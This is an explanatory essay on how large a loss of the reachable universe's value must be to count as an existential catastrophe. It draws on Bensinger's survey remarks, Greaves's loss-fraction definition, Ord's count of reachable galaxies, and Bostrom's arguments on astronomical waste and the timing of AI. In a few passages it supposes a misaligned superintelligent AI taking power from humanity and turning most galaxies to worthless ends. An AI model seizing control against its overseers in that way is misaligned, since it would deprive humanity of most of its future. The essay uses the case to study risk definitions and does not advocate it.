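# What fraction of the reachable universe must be lost to AI for the loss to be an existential catastrophe

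## The claim about one galaxy and ten percent, and the terms it uses

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity's future or permanently removes a large part of its value. Many of the scenarios that worry AI risk researchers are so bad that they clearly qualify without a precise definition of "a large part". In June 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, discussed smaller losses after publishing the results of a survey on those risks. He wrote that losing a single galaxy would not by itself be an existential catastrophe, since a galaxy is a tiny part of everything humanity could reach, "even though it's enormously important in absolute terms". He wrote that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies "would be a clear existential catastrophe".

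Bensinger's questionnaire asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of failures in AI safety. He posted it in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* so that people could predict the answers. A reader said that a similar phrase, "less than maximum potential", invites especially high probabilities, because people are unlikely to set up the future perfectly and small differences in the set-up could have huge effects later. Bensinger replied that he had deliberately avoided that phrase because the loss of a single galaxy would count under it.

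A future 99.9% as good as it could have been is a failure, in the same category as extinction, if the standard is "less than maximum potential", but a triumph if the standard is "drastically less". Even Bensinger's own wording left one reader unsure, because 0.1% of an almost unlimited quantity is itself almost unlimited, and "drastically" might refer to that amount. Bensinger answered that he meant a large relative change, which he had hoped the word "overall" would convey. Another difficulty, for one respondent, was that the question seemed to cover both a destroyed world and a future far better than the present that could have been far better still. That respondent chose an answer between the two, and noted that it would have been lower for the destroyed world alone.

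### Why extinction is too narrow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Questions about galaxies and percentages concern the second kind of outcome. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* distinguishes an existential catastrophe from an existential risk, which is the risk that such a catastrophe happens. Writers often miss this distinction. For example, a paper on pandemics gave each pandemic of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, that makes little sense, because any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction.

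Confusing existential catastrophe with extinction is a more common mistake. Bensinger said he had made it himself when he was new to the subject. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tries extinction as a definition and revises it several times. The universe will eventually become uninhabitable whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. The biological species *Homo sapiens* doesn't matter for its own sake, so its replacement by descendants or successors with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling need not be a loss. An empty Earth would also not be an existential catastrophe if people lived equally well on other planets. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

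That concept is usable, but it leaves out several outcomes that are about as bad, in which people survive but most of the future's value is lost. In one of Greaves's cases, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves survivors at subsistence level, and technological civilisation never returns. In another, an oppressive regime gains permanent control of the whole world, and most future people live badly under it. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction come any sooner.

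*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, goes further and calls extinction "neither necessary nor sufficient" for existential catastrophe. In its AI example, a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, has goals that differ from ours and takes power from humanity. It creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people have conserved the giant panda. Greaves gives an opposite example, in which AI systems that feel nothing replace humanity entirely and then create large numbers of other creatures with very good lives. Humanity is extinct, but judged impartially, this need not be an existential catastrophe.

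An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the future against the wishes of humans, could leave people alive with the systems giving up very little. An estimate of AI risk that counted only deaths would treat that outcome as safe. If humanity kept one galaxy and the AI systems used all the others for worthless ends, people in that galaxy might live better than anyone alive today, and for billions of years. But humanity would have kept the tiny share and lost the rest, the reverse of Bensinger's first example. If value is roughly proportional to the number of galaxies, this outcome is much closer to extinction than to success.

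The loss also does not require a hostile machine. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports on another questionnaire for AI safety and governance researchers. The questionnaire's definition of an AI catastrophe included cases where humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Such an outcome might not look like a disaster to the people living in it. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted on this point by Convergence Analysis, compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the damage may already be permanent.

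### The loss fraction and the threshold

Bensinger's percentages are shares of the reachable universe, which is everything that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever travel to. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are moving away from us, and those beyond a certain distance can never be reached, even by a ship travelling at almost the speed of light. The matter and energy in the reachable universe, considered as resources, are called the cosmic endowment.

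The loss fraction, written *L*, is the share of the future's value that an event removes. Greaves supplies a good way of fixing the whole from which the share comes. She identifies the value of humanity's future with the amount of value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Let *A* be the value of the world if the event does not happen, *B* its value if the event does happen, and *E* its value if humanity dies out now. Then

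*L* = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* − *E*)

Extinction now makes *B* equal to *E*, so *L* is 1, or 100%. An event that changes nothing has an *L* of 0. A future worse than extinction, such as one full of suffering, has an *L* above 1.

A small example shows why *E* is subtracted. Let *A* be 1,100, *B* 1,090 and *E* 1,000. The event has lowered the value of the world by less than 1%, but it has removed 10% of what humanity's survival was worth. The other 1,000 units might be the happy lives of an alien civilisation that humans never meet. Greaves wants to leave such lives out of the sum, and rightly, because otherwise the end of all life from Earth could fall below any threshold if the universe contained enough flourishing aliens. On this point she writes that what interests us is "the absolute value loss" and not the proportion lost "in some grand cosmic sense". She is excluding the aliens' lives here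 without rejecting proportions altogether, since the definition she goes on to consider refers to the loss of "a large fraction" of the value of humanity's future.

The threshold, written *t*, is the loss fraction above which an event counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's "large fraction" and Bostrom's "drastically" both imply a threshold, but neither author gives a number. Bensinger's two examples place *t* between a single galaxy's share and 10%, which is a very wide range if there are many reachable galaxies. Authors also differ over whether *A* stands for the future that would really have happened, an average of the possible futures, or the best one.

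The survey asked about the value of the future, but Bensinger answered in galaxies. Losing a tenth of the galaxies means losing a tenth of the value only if each additional galaxy, used equally well, adds the same amount of value. Someone who thinks that value approaches a ceiling as galaxies are added could think that losing 10% of them would reduce it very little.

### What would have to be true for the remark to hold

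Bensinger's remark depends on astronomy as well as ethics, because one galaxy is a negligible share only if many galaxies are within reach. If the expansion of the universe had left only ten within reach, losing one would mean losing 10%, and the two examples would contradict each other.

It is debatable whether an existential catastrophe should be defined by the share of resources lost. A galaxy like ours holds roughly a hundred billion stars, so in absolute terms its loss would exceed everything humanity has ever lost. Bensinger grants this but still doesn't call it an existential catastrophe. His choice looks better when applied to a humanity that could never leave the solar system. Its extinction would destroy far less than a galaxy's worth of resources, but also everything those people could ever have had. If the threshold were one galaxy's worth of loss, their extinction would not count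 as an existential catastrophe, which seems plainly wrong. A definition by share gets this case right, but it ignores how much is at stake. Losing 1% of an enormous future may be worse than losing the whole of a small one, yet only the smaller loss would count as existential.

The remark gives no reason for the 10% figure beyond the word "clear", and other people in the same discussion thought it far too low. One consideration in its favour is that fairly small permanent losses can outweigh a fairly small chance of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would eliminate the 1% risk of extinction from such attacks during the century, but it would also make civilisation more uniform and authoritarian, and so lower the value of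 the future by 5% at all times.

If the future without such a government is worth 100 provided extinction is avoided, and extinction is worth nothing, then refusing the government has an expected value of 99 (a 99% chance of 100). Accepting it yields 95, so refusal is clearly better, other risks aside. But Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. On the usual understanding of that term, following the rule would mean accepting the government, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

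The verdict depends on the threshold *t*. At 4%, the government itself counts as an existential catastrophe that is certain to happen, so the same rule rejects it. At Bensinger's 10%, the rule again recommends the worse option, so his threshold, which seemed low to some of his readers, is still too high for the rule to pick the better option in this case. The paper concludes that people who care about the long-term future should stop treating existential catastrophe as the only thing worth preventing. It does not call for a lower threshold, and someone who accepts its conclusion can take a 5% loss very seriously while keeping *t* at 10% or even 90%.

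## How many galaxies can be reached, and what share one of them is

A civilisation that left Earth now at almost the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies. On that count, Bensinger's single galaxy is one part in 20 billion, and his 10% is two billion galaxies. The count could be wrong by a wide margin, but only an enormous error would make one galaxy more than a tiny share of the total.

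In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) derives the figure from the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills all of space, makes the universe expand faster and faster forever. He treats the figure as an upper limit because nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, and spacecraft may travel much more slowly.

### Why expansion limits travel

Gravity holds planets, galaxies and groups of galaxies together, so expansion widens only the gaps between groups. In the standard model those gaps will eventually double every 12 billion years, so a ship moving at a steady speed passes fewer and fewer groups per billion years. To simplify calculations, cosmologists use today's distances throughout. A galaxy that is 10 billion light years away now is still counted as 10 billion light years away however far it later recedes.

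Suppose the gaps doubled exactly every 12 billion years, starting today. In the first 12 billion years, light leaving Earth would cover about 8.7 billion light years of today's distances. It would cover half as much in the next 12 billion years, and half of that in the 12 billion after. The light never stops, but the running total never passes 17.3 billion light years. Space is at present expanding slightly faster than this in proportion to its size, and with the measured values Ord gets 16.5 billion light years. The general formula is

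*D* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), taken from now to the infinite future

where *c* is the speed of light and *a*(*t*) is the size of the gaps at time *t* divided by their size today. If *a* grows fast enough, *D* is finite. Cosmologists call the sphere at that distance the event horizon, and nothing we do from now on can affect anything outside it.

We can see many galaxies that are too far away to reach, because their light set out billions of years ago, when the distances were much smaller. A ray of light that left at the Big Bang and travelled forever would cover 62.9 billion light years, measured in today's distances. In the 13.8 billion years since then, it would have covered 46.4 billion of those, which is why we can see that far. A ray leaving today can cover only the remaining 16.5 billion. The visible sphere has about 22 times the volume of the reachable one, so we could reach fewer than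 5% of the galaxies we can see.

Ord points out that we can reach some galaxies beyond 14.4 billion light years, the distance at which galaxies begin to recede from us faster than light. People often mistake that distance for the limit. The space around a ray travelling away from Earth is also receding from Earth, and the ray's own motion adds to that, so it can catch up with galaxies that recede faster than light. By volume, about a third of the reachable galaxies lie beyond 14.4 billion light years.

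### One galaxy, 10% and the yearly loss

Ord starts from an estimate that space contains 0.0009 galaxies for every cube a million light years on a side. Multiplying this by the volume inside the horizon gives around 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. One galaxy is then 0.000000005% of the total. Ten percent is two billion galaxies, roughly the number within 8.2 billion light years. That is half the distance to the horizon, and the farthest anyone could go and still get home or send a message back.

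The horizon closes in by about one light year every year. On average, about three galaxies a year pass out of reach, though they leave in whole groups or clusters. The yearly loss is about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Losing a single galaxy therefore reduces the space humanity can reach by as much as setting out four months late.

Bensinger made a similar comparison, writing that, as he understood it, each day of delay loses "hundreds of thousands of stars". At Ord's rate this is far too low. The reachable galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so one part in 5 billion is at least 200 billion stars a year, or more than 500 million a day. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because he wanted an example of a loss that is huge in amount but tiny as a share, and a day's delay still loses less than one part in a trillion of those stars.

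If humanity waits a million years to set out, it loses 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. Waiting a hundred million years loses about 2%, and waiting a billion years about 20%. Humanity would have to wait nearly 600 million years to lose Bensinger's 10% this way. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together with our own, will remain within reach.

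### Slower ships

A ship that travels at a constant fraction of the speed of light can reach that same fraction of the distance light can reach. The number of galaxies within reach depends on volume, so it is proportional to the cube of that distance. At half the speed of light, a civilisation could reach an eighth of the galaxies reachable at the speed of light. At a tenth, it could reach a thousandth of them, or 20 million.

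Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, arrive at lower numbers for ships that accelerate once and then coast.

| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Galaxies in reach if the ship keeps up its speed (Ord's rule) | Galaxies in reach if it coasts (Armstrong and Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 80% | 10 billion | 762 million |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 116 million |

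The two columns differ by a factor of about 20 in the last row, nearly all of which comes from two differences in method. Expansion gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies around it, so a ship launched at half the speed of light gets about 4 billion light years from home if it coasts and about 8 billion if it keeps re-accelerating. Halving the distance divides the volume by eight. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only "bright" galaxies, which gives them fewer than half as many as Ord in the same volume.

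Even with the smallest number in the table, one galaxy is less than a millionth of one percent of the total. With that number, 10% of the total is about 12 million galaxies instead of two billion, so the number of galaxies in a 10% share depends heavily on speed.

### Travel that stops near home

Bensinger's first example fails if only about ten galaxies are within reach, and two natural stopping places contain fewer large galaxies than that.

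The first is the Milky Way. A ship starting from Earth's position needs to travel at about 0.2% of the speed of light to escape the galaxy's gravity. Slower ships might escape by moving outward in stages or by stopping at stars that drift between galaxies, but a civilisation that couldn't leave would be confined to the Milky Way. If it lost that one galaxy, *L*, measured in resources, would be 100%.

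Most of the Local Group's mass lies in two of its 55 galaxies, the Milky Way and Andromeda, and the rest are mostly dwarfs. Each galaxy is less than 2% of the group by count, but losing either of the two large ones would remove about a third of the group's resources or more, if the smaller has at least half the mass of the larger and the dwarfs add little. Someone confined to the Local Group could lose six dwarfs, more than 10% of the galaxies, with little effect on their total resources. The count will also change over time, because the two large galaxies will merge and, by about 450 billion years from now, will have absorbed the dwarfs as well.

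It is hard to say how likely such confinement is. Ord notes that a craft crossing between groups would have to survive for millions of years in empty space, then slow down and build an outpost at the other end. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation able to travel between stars could travel between galaxies with little extra difficulty. Their probes would each carry a 30-gram device that builds copies of itself from asteroids, and solar collectors made from the planet Mercury would power the launches. They calculate that launching two fusion-powered probes to each of 762 million galaxies would take about six hours if the collectors captured a third of the sun's output. If each device weighed 500 tons, the launches would take 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale.

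Nobody has built anything like this. The calculation suggests that energy is unlikely to be an obstacle, but the plan could still fail on durability, braking or self-copying machinery. Unless one of these proves impossible for any civilisation, however old, the Local Group case is possible but shouldn't be the basis for planning.

### Galaxies of unequal size

Star counts are also uncertain at the largest scale, but this matters less because no single galaxy holds close to 10% of the reachable stars. Armstrong and Sandberg put the Milky Way at about 250 billion stars. Given Ord's range for the number of reachable stars, that is between one in 4 billion and one in 400 billion of them. A galaxy with a hundred times as many stars would hold at most one in 40 million.

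The number of galaxies is a little arbitrary. Astronomers may find many more small, faint ones, which would raise the count and make the average galaxy smaller, but the total amount of stars and gas within reach would be much the same.

Galaxy size matters more in Bensinger's second example, because the two billion smallest galaxies would contain far less than 10% of the stars and the two billion largest far more. Size mostly stops mattering if the loss covers a large region of space, because matter is spread fairly evenly over distances well above 300 million light years. A tenth of the reachable volume then contains about a tenth of everything in it, including the dark matter and thin gas that make up 98% of all matter. If a civilisation ever learned to use those, volume would be a better measure of its resources than the number of galaxies, though value may not follow resources.

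### If dark energy is changing

The event horizon exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating strongly enough. Physicists describe dark energy by a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, and the standard model sets *w* at exactly −1 for all time. Ord considers other values. If *w* were constant between −1 and −1/3, the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite. If it were above −1/3, a ship could keep passing new galaxies for ever. If it were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms.

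When he wrote, measurements put *w* within about 10% of −1. There is now some evidence that *w* changes over time. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines six years of observations by the Dark Energy Survey with other data and fits the formula *w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*), with *a* as before. The best fit has *w*₀ = −0.82 and *w*ₐ = −0.63, so *w* is −0.82 today and rising. If the formula continued to hold, *w* would pass −1/3 when the gaps between groups are about 1.8 times their present size, and the limit on travel would eventually disappear. But the formula is fitted to past data and may not hold that far into the future. The result is also 3.0 standard deviations from the standard model, well short of the five that physicists usually want before claiming a discovery.

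Other recent work is mixed. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports that reanalyses of the exploding stars used to measure distances have narrowed the disagreement with the standard model. In June, Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that the acceleration continues, but an expansion that accelerates today can slow down later. Some theorists would welcome a slowdown because a permanent event horizon conflicts with string theory, as *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025) explains.

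The universe might even collapse. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted one model of dark energy to the data and found a 93.8% preference for a future change that may end in collapse. That percentage holds only within their model. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls collapse a "remote possibility", which seems a fairer description of the overall evidence.

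The outcome hardly matters for Bensinger's first example. If more galaxies can be reached, one of them is an even smaller share. A collapse would leave less time to travel, but one galaxy would be 10% of the total only if the reachable number fell from 20 billion to about ten. His second example has an odd problem if the limit on reachable galaxies disappears altogether, because 10% of an infinite number of galaxies is also infinite.

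### Other civilisations

Ord doubts that humanity would get an infinite share even then. In an endless universe, other civilisations would arise somewhere, however rare they were, and their territories would eventually meet ours on every side. Other civilisations could also limit our expansion in a similar way well inside the present horizon.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that it probably will. They assume that intelligent life requires several very unlikely evolutionary steps, perhaps six. The chance of completing *n* such steps rises with the *n*-th power of the time available, so most intelligent life ought to appear on long-lived planets, far later than now. That makes humans look strangely early. They explain this by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent new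 ones from arising in their territory, so a species like ours has to appear before then. We see no such territories, which they take as evidence that civilisations expand very fast, since a slow-moving one would be visible long before it arrived.

On their estimates, expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants expanded in the same way, their total would be at least several hundred times smaller than Ord's. One galaxy would still be no more than 0.001% of that total, and 10% would be between 10,000 and 3 million galaxies. Humanity could not lose two billion galaxies, because it would never have had that many. Galaxies that aliens would hold whether or not the catastrophe happened are excluded from the loss fraction,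 because humanity would not have them in either case.

Neighbours would also increase the loss from delay. Suppose they were approaching from every side at the same speed as our own ships, and would meet us in 200 million years if we left now. If we left a million years late, our ships would have travelled for only 199.5 million years when we met, because the neighbours would have kept approaching while we waited. We would cover 0.25% less distance and reach about 0.75% less volume, nearly forty times the 0.02% lost to a million years' delay in an empty universe.

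The case for crowded space depends heavily on humans having appeared early. Several other calculations, most of which leave out the unlikely steps, find nothing very unusual about when we appeared. Hanson and colleagues accept that the puzzle of our earliness goes away if there were fewer than three such steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years. Civilisations like ours may also rarely expand. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) treats the fraction that do as an unknown, *q*, and multiplies it by the rate at which such civilisations appear. If that product is small enough, nearly all of the 20 billion galaxies are still unclaimed.

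## Astronomical waste: losses that are vast in amount and tiny as a share

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that a short delay in settling the universe could prevent far more lives than there are people today, yet matter less than a tiny change in the risk of extinction. His argument is the usual reason for judging losses on a cosmic scale by their share of the total.

### Bostrom's argument

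The argument starts from the fact that usable resources are disappearing all the time. Stars radiate energy into empty space, where nobody can recover it. An advanced civilisation could have used that energy to support people with good lives.

To estimate how many, Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes our own. He says we could be less sure that no other civilisation would reach a larger region first. He assumes the supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated brains at once (10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷). If simulated brains can have experiences like ours and each life lasts about a century, each century of delay would lose 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second.

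Bostrom gives a second figure that doesn't depend on simulated minds. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. He doesn't rely on Milan Ćirković's much higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century, because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

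He also assumes that these lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because people commonly think that most lives are worth living even now, and a civilisation that could settle a supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. But it might not do so. Someone who expects future lives to be bad on balance has no reason to regret a delay. Someone who expects the good and the bad to cancel out exactly can't calculate a loss fraction, because *A* − *E*, the value of humanity's survival, is then zero.

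The last assumption, an ethical one, is that value adds up across people and that a good life counts as much later as it does now. On this assumption, friendship, character and beauty could matter as well as pleasure. Some goods, such as diversity, could grow more slowly as the population rises, as long as another important part of the good keeps adding up. The assumption doesn't hold on views where all value approaches a ceiling.

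Bostrom argues that utilitarians should follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", even though these premises seem to imply that bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost anything else a person could do. His reason is that humanity might never settle the universe at all, which would be a far greater loss than a delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. He says cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

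Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the value lost through delay, but other authors often use it for the value that extinction would destroy. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* suggests calling the second "astronomical stakes" and keeping the older phrase for Bostrom's meaning.

### Where the ten million years come from

Bostrom doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let *p* be the probability that humanity eventually settles the universe, *r* the share of the future's value lost per year of delay, and *d* the delay in years. The expected value of the future is then proportional to *p*(1 − *rd*). Accepting the delay in return for one more percentage point of probability is worthwhile if

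(*p* + 0.01)(1 − *rd*) > *p*

If success is already likely, this condition is roughly *rd* < 0.01, so the longest acceptable delay is 0.01/*r*. If a galaxy can support people for a billion years, and every year is worth the same, each year of delay loses a billionth of the total value, and the longest acceptable delay is 10 million years. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, so the acceptable delay is longer too, which explains the word "over".

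On the same assumption, each second of delay wastes about one part in 30 quadrillion of the total. The share is the same whether the loss per second is 10²⁹ simulated lives or 10¹³ biological ones, because the total changes in proportion.

Two other estimates of *r* are lower. Christiano (2013) argues in *Astronomical waste* that in a universe at least 10 billion years old, the value within reach is very unlikely to be shrinking by more than about one part in 10 billion a year. If it had always shrunk much faster than that, little would be left. This argument is rough, and Ord calculates that the reachable universe is shrinking faster than Christiano's limit, by one part in 5 billion a year. Both rates still support Bostrom's conclusion. Reducing risk by one percentage point is worth 50 million years of delay at Ord's rate and 100 million at Christiano's.

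Bostrom estimates how many lives are lost per second of delay, counting those that people would have lived in the meantime, whereas Ord counts the galaxies that pass out of reach. If a civilisation could store energy and use it slowly, people could live those lives later, and the only real loss would be energy that had already been wasted or passed out of reach. Ord expects that most lives could come very late, after the groups of galaxies have lost contact with one another.

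He draws the same practical lesson as Bostrom. A year's delay makes up for the loss it causes if it improves either humanity's chance of setting out or what humanity does in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. If a ten-year delay lowered the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the gain would be about 500,000 times the loss.

The less likely settlement is, the less delay matters compared with raising *p*, the probability that settlement happens. If *p* is 50%, one more percentage point raises the expected value of the future by 2%, which would justify about twice as long a delay as when *p* is near 100%. If *p* is 1%, another point doubles the expected value, which would justify losing half the reachable universe. A lower *p* also reduces the total at stake, and if settlement is physically impossible, caution cannot raise *p*, so there is no astronomical loss to prevent.

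The exchange rate depends more on whether we have neighbours. In the earlier example, where expanding civilisations would meet ours in 200 million years, a million years' delay lost about 0.75% of the volume we could otherwise have reached. A percentage point of risk would then be equivalent to only about 1.3 million years of delay. Bostrom's figure is too high in that case, but a delay of a few decades would still reduce that volume by less than one part in a million.

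### One galaxy and 10% as delays

At a loss rate of one part in 5 billion a year, Bensinger's loss of one galaxy in 20 billion equals a delay of three months, and his loss of ten percent equals a delay of 500 million years.

| Loss | Delay at Ord's rate (1 in 5 billion a year) | Delay at the rate implied by Bostrom (1 in a billion) | Delay at Christiano's limit (1 in 10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
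| One galaxy | 3 months | 18 days | 6 months |
| 0.1% | 5 million years | 1 million years | 10 million years |
| 1% | 50 million years | 10 million years | 100 million years |
| 10% | 500 million years | 100 million years | 1 billion years |

The earlier figure of four months for one galaxy came from Ord's rounded count of three galaxies a year.

The table uses a constant loss rate of one part in 5 billion a year, but the actual rate falls as the reachable region shrinks. At the constant rate, everything would be out of reach after 5 billion years, whereas Ord calculates that about 20% of the galaxies would still be reachable after 10 billion. The difference is small over the first few hundred million years. A 10% loss takes nearly 600 million years instead of 500 million.

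The speed of the ships hardly affects the last row, because Ord finds that the proportion lost to a given delay is about the same at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Speed does affect the first row, because slower ships can reach fewer galaxies. One galaxy is equivalent to a delay of two years at half the speed of light, and of 250 years at a tenth.

Discounting makes a much bigger difference. If value counts for 3% less with each year before it arrives, postponing the whole future by one year reduces its present value by 3%. A delay of about four months then loses as much value as a percentage point of risk, and a delay of three and a half years loses as much as Bensinger's 10%. Most galaxies would count for practically nothing, since reaching half of them would take 30 billion years even at the speed of light.

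Bostrom says that some discounting would leave his conclusion unchanged. With a constant discount rate, that is true of his ten-million-year figure only if the rate is at most about one part in a billion a year, far below any rate economists use. Utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods, and a good life doesn't seem less valuable just because it happens later. But the comparison between one galaxy and 10% of them depends on utilitarians being right to reject discounting.

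### What Bostrom cannot have meant by "drastically"

Linch Zhang, who took part in the online discussion of Bensinger's survey, used the exchange rate to look for a lower limit on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom contrasts existential risk with delays of "years or decades", so presumably such a delay isn't an existential catastrophe. Zhang took "decades" to mean at most ten, or 100 years. If a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the future, a delay of 100 years loses one part in 10 million. A loss that small can't be what Bostrom meant by "drastically" curtailing humanity's potential.

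Galaxies that pass out of reach during a delay never come back. So if a delay doesn't qualify as an existential catastrophe, that must be because the loss is too small, not because the delay is temporary.

Zhang's limit is equivalent to about 2,000 galaxies, so it supports Bensinger's view that losing one galaxy is not an existential catastrophe. It provides very little evidence about his other example, which is a million times larger. Zhang pointed out that the limit was far below the 0.1% the two of them had been discussing. Zhang also thought Bostrom's phrase "drastically curtail" read more like poetic language than a clear boundary.

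Bostrom's paper might support a higher minimum threshold of about 1%. If a 10-million-year delay were itself an existential catastrophe, accepting it to remove one percentage point of risk would make a catastrophe certain, so his maxim would forbid a trade that he considers worthwhile. This is weak evidence, though. He chose the example to show how little delay matters, and the same reasoning applied to a delay that lost half the future but removed 50 percentage points of risk would put the threshold above 50%. The maxim is a good approximation to maximising expected value when the only alternative to reducing risk is a tiny gain in speed, but it isn't a precise rule for comparing large partial losses.

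### Counting only people alive today

Zhang's limit also depends on counting everyone who might ever live. On person-affecting views, our obligations are to people who exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create a happy person is no loss to anyone. Bostrom considered this objection in 2003. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, each person alive would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be an enormous disaster, but comparable to poverty or disease, and preventing it wouldn't take priority over everything else.

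If medicine has even a 1% chance of keeping some of them alive until then, they may have an astronomical amount to gain. But they would have to survive the wait, so speed would matter to them as well as safety.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this view to the question of when to build AI far more capable than people. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that such an AI, if it went well, would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, or about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it now is better for them than never launching it when

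(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A third option is to wait while researchers make the AI safer. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. If the AI is already fairly safe, a year's wait gives the average person a 2.5% chance of missing 1,400 years of life. Subtracting the year they live in the meantime, they lose about 34 years of expected life. One percentage point of extinction risk takes away 14 years. Removing a point of risk therefore justifies waiting up to about five months, compared with over 10 million years in the 2003 paper, where all possible future people count.

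With the same numbers, a 100-year delay to a perfectly safe launch would leave only about 8% of today's people alive to benefit. The average person would get about 150 years of life instead of 1,400, a loss of nearly 90%. The delay Zhang used as an example of a negligible loss would therefore be well above Bensinger's 10%. Losing two billion distant galaxies, however, might take nothing from people alive today.

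In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critic that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. The 2026 paper leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

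We can also care about the distant future without relying on the value of creating people. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* compares this concern to conservation work, which matters because of the people whose lives it will affect. If humanity survives, it matters that its future goes well, and it matters more the more people there are. This seems right, but the argument applies more easily to a future in which everyone's life is 10% worse than to one with 10% fewer galaxies and therefore fewer people.

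### Why the criterion can't be an amount

If an existential catastrophe were defined by the amount lost, a very short delay in settling space could qualify, even with a threshold as high as eight billion lives, roughly the number of people alive today. Even on Bostrom's lower count, a delay of a thousandth of a second loses more potential lives than that.

Almost any decision with lasting effects could change the date of settlement by a thousandth of a second. When a government chooses between two research budgets, one of them will probably delay settlement slightly, and choosing that one would count as an existential catastrophe. The probability of existential catastrophe would then be close to 100% whatever anyone did, and the term would no longer help us decide what to work on.

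Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the right number of lives depends on what kind of lives the future contains. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁹ lives. If the future consists of simulated minds, a one-second delay would lose that many lives and so count as an existential catastrophe. If it consists of biological humans, who could live about 10³⁰ lives in the supercluster over a billion years, a catastrophe would require losing 10% of the future. A threshold set as a share would require losing the same proportion in both cases.

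### Small shares can still be worth preventing

Losing a small share can still matter. When Zhang asked whether Bensinger thought losing 0.1% of the future was acceptable, Bensinger replied that it would obviously be "very bad" and that people should avoid it if possible. He just didn't think it was quite an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. By Bostrom's lower estimate, 0.1% of the lives that the supercluster could support over a billion years is 10²⁷ lives.

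As the world government example showed, a small but certain loss can matter as much as a small risk of extinction, since losing 0.1% of the reachable universe for certain is the same expected loss as a 0.1% chance of losing all of it. Delays of years or decades are negligible by this standard, because even a century's delay would lose far less than 0.1%.

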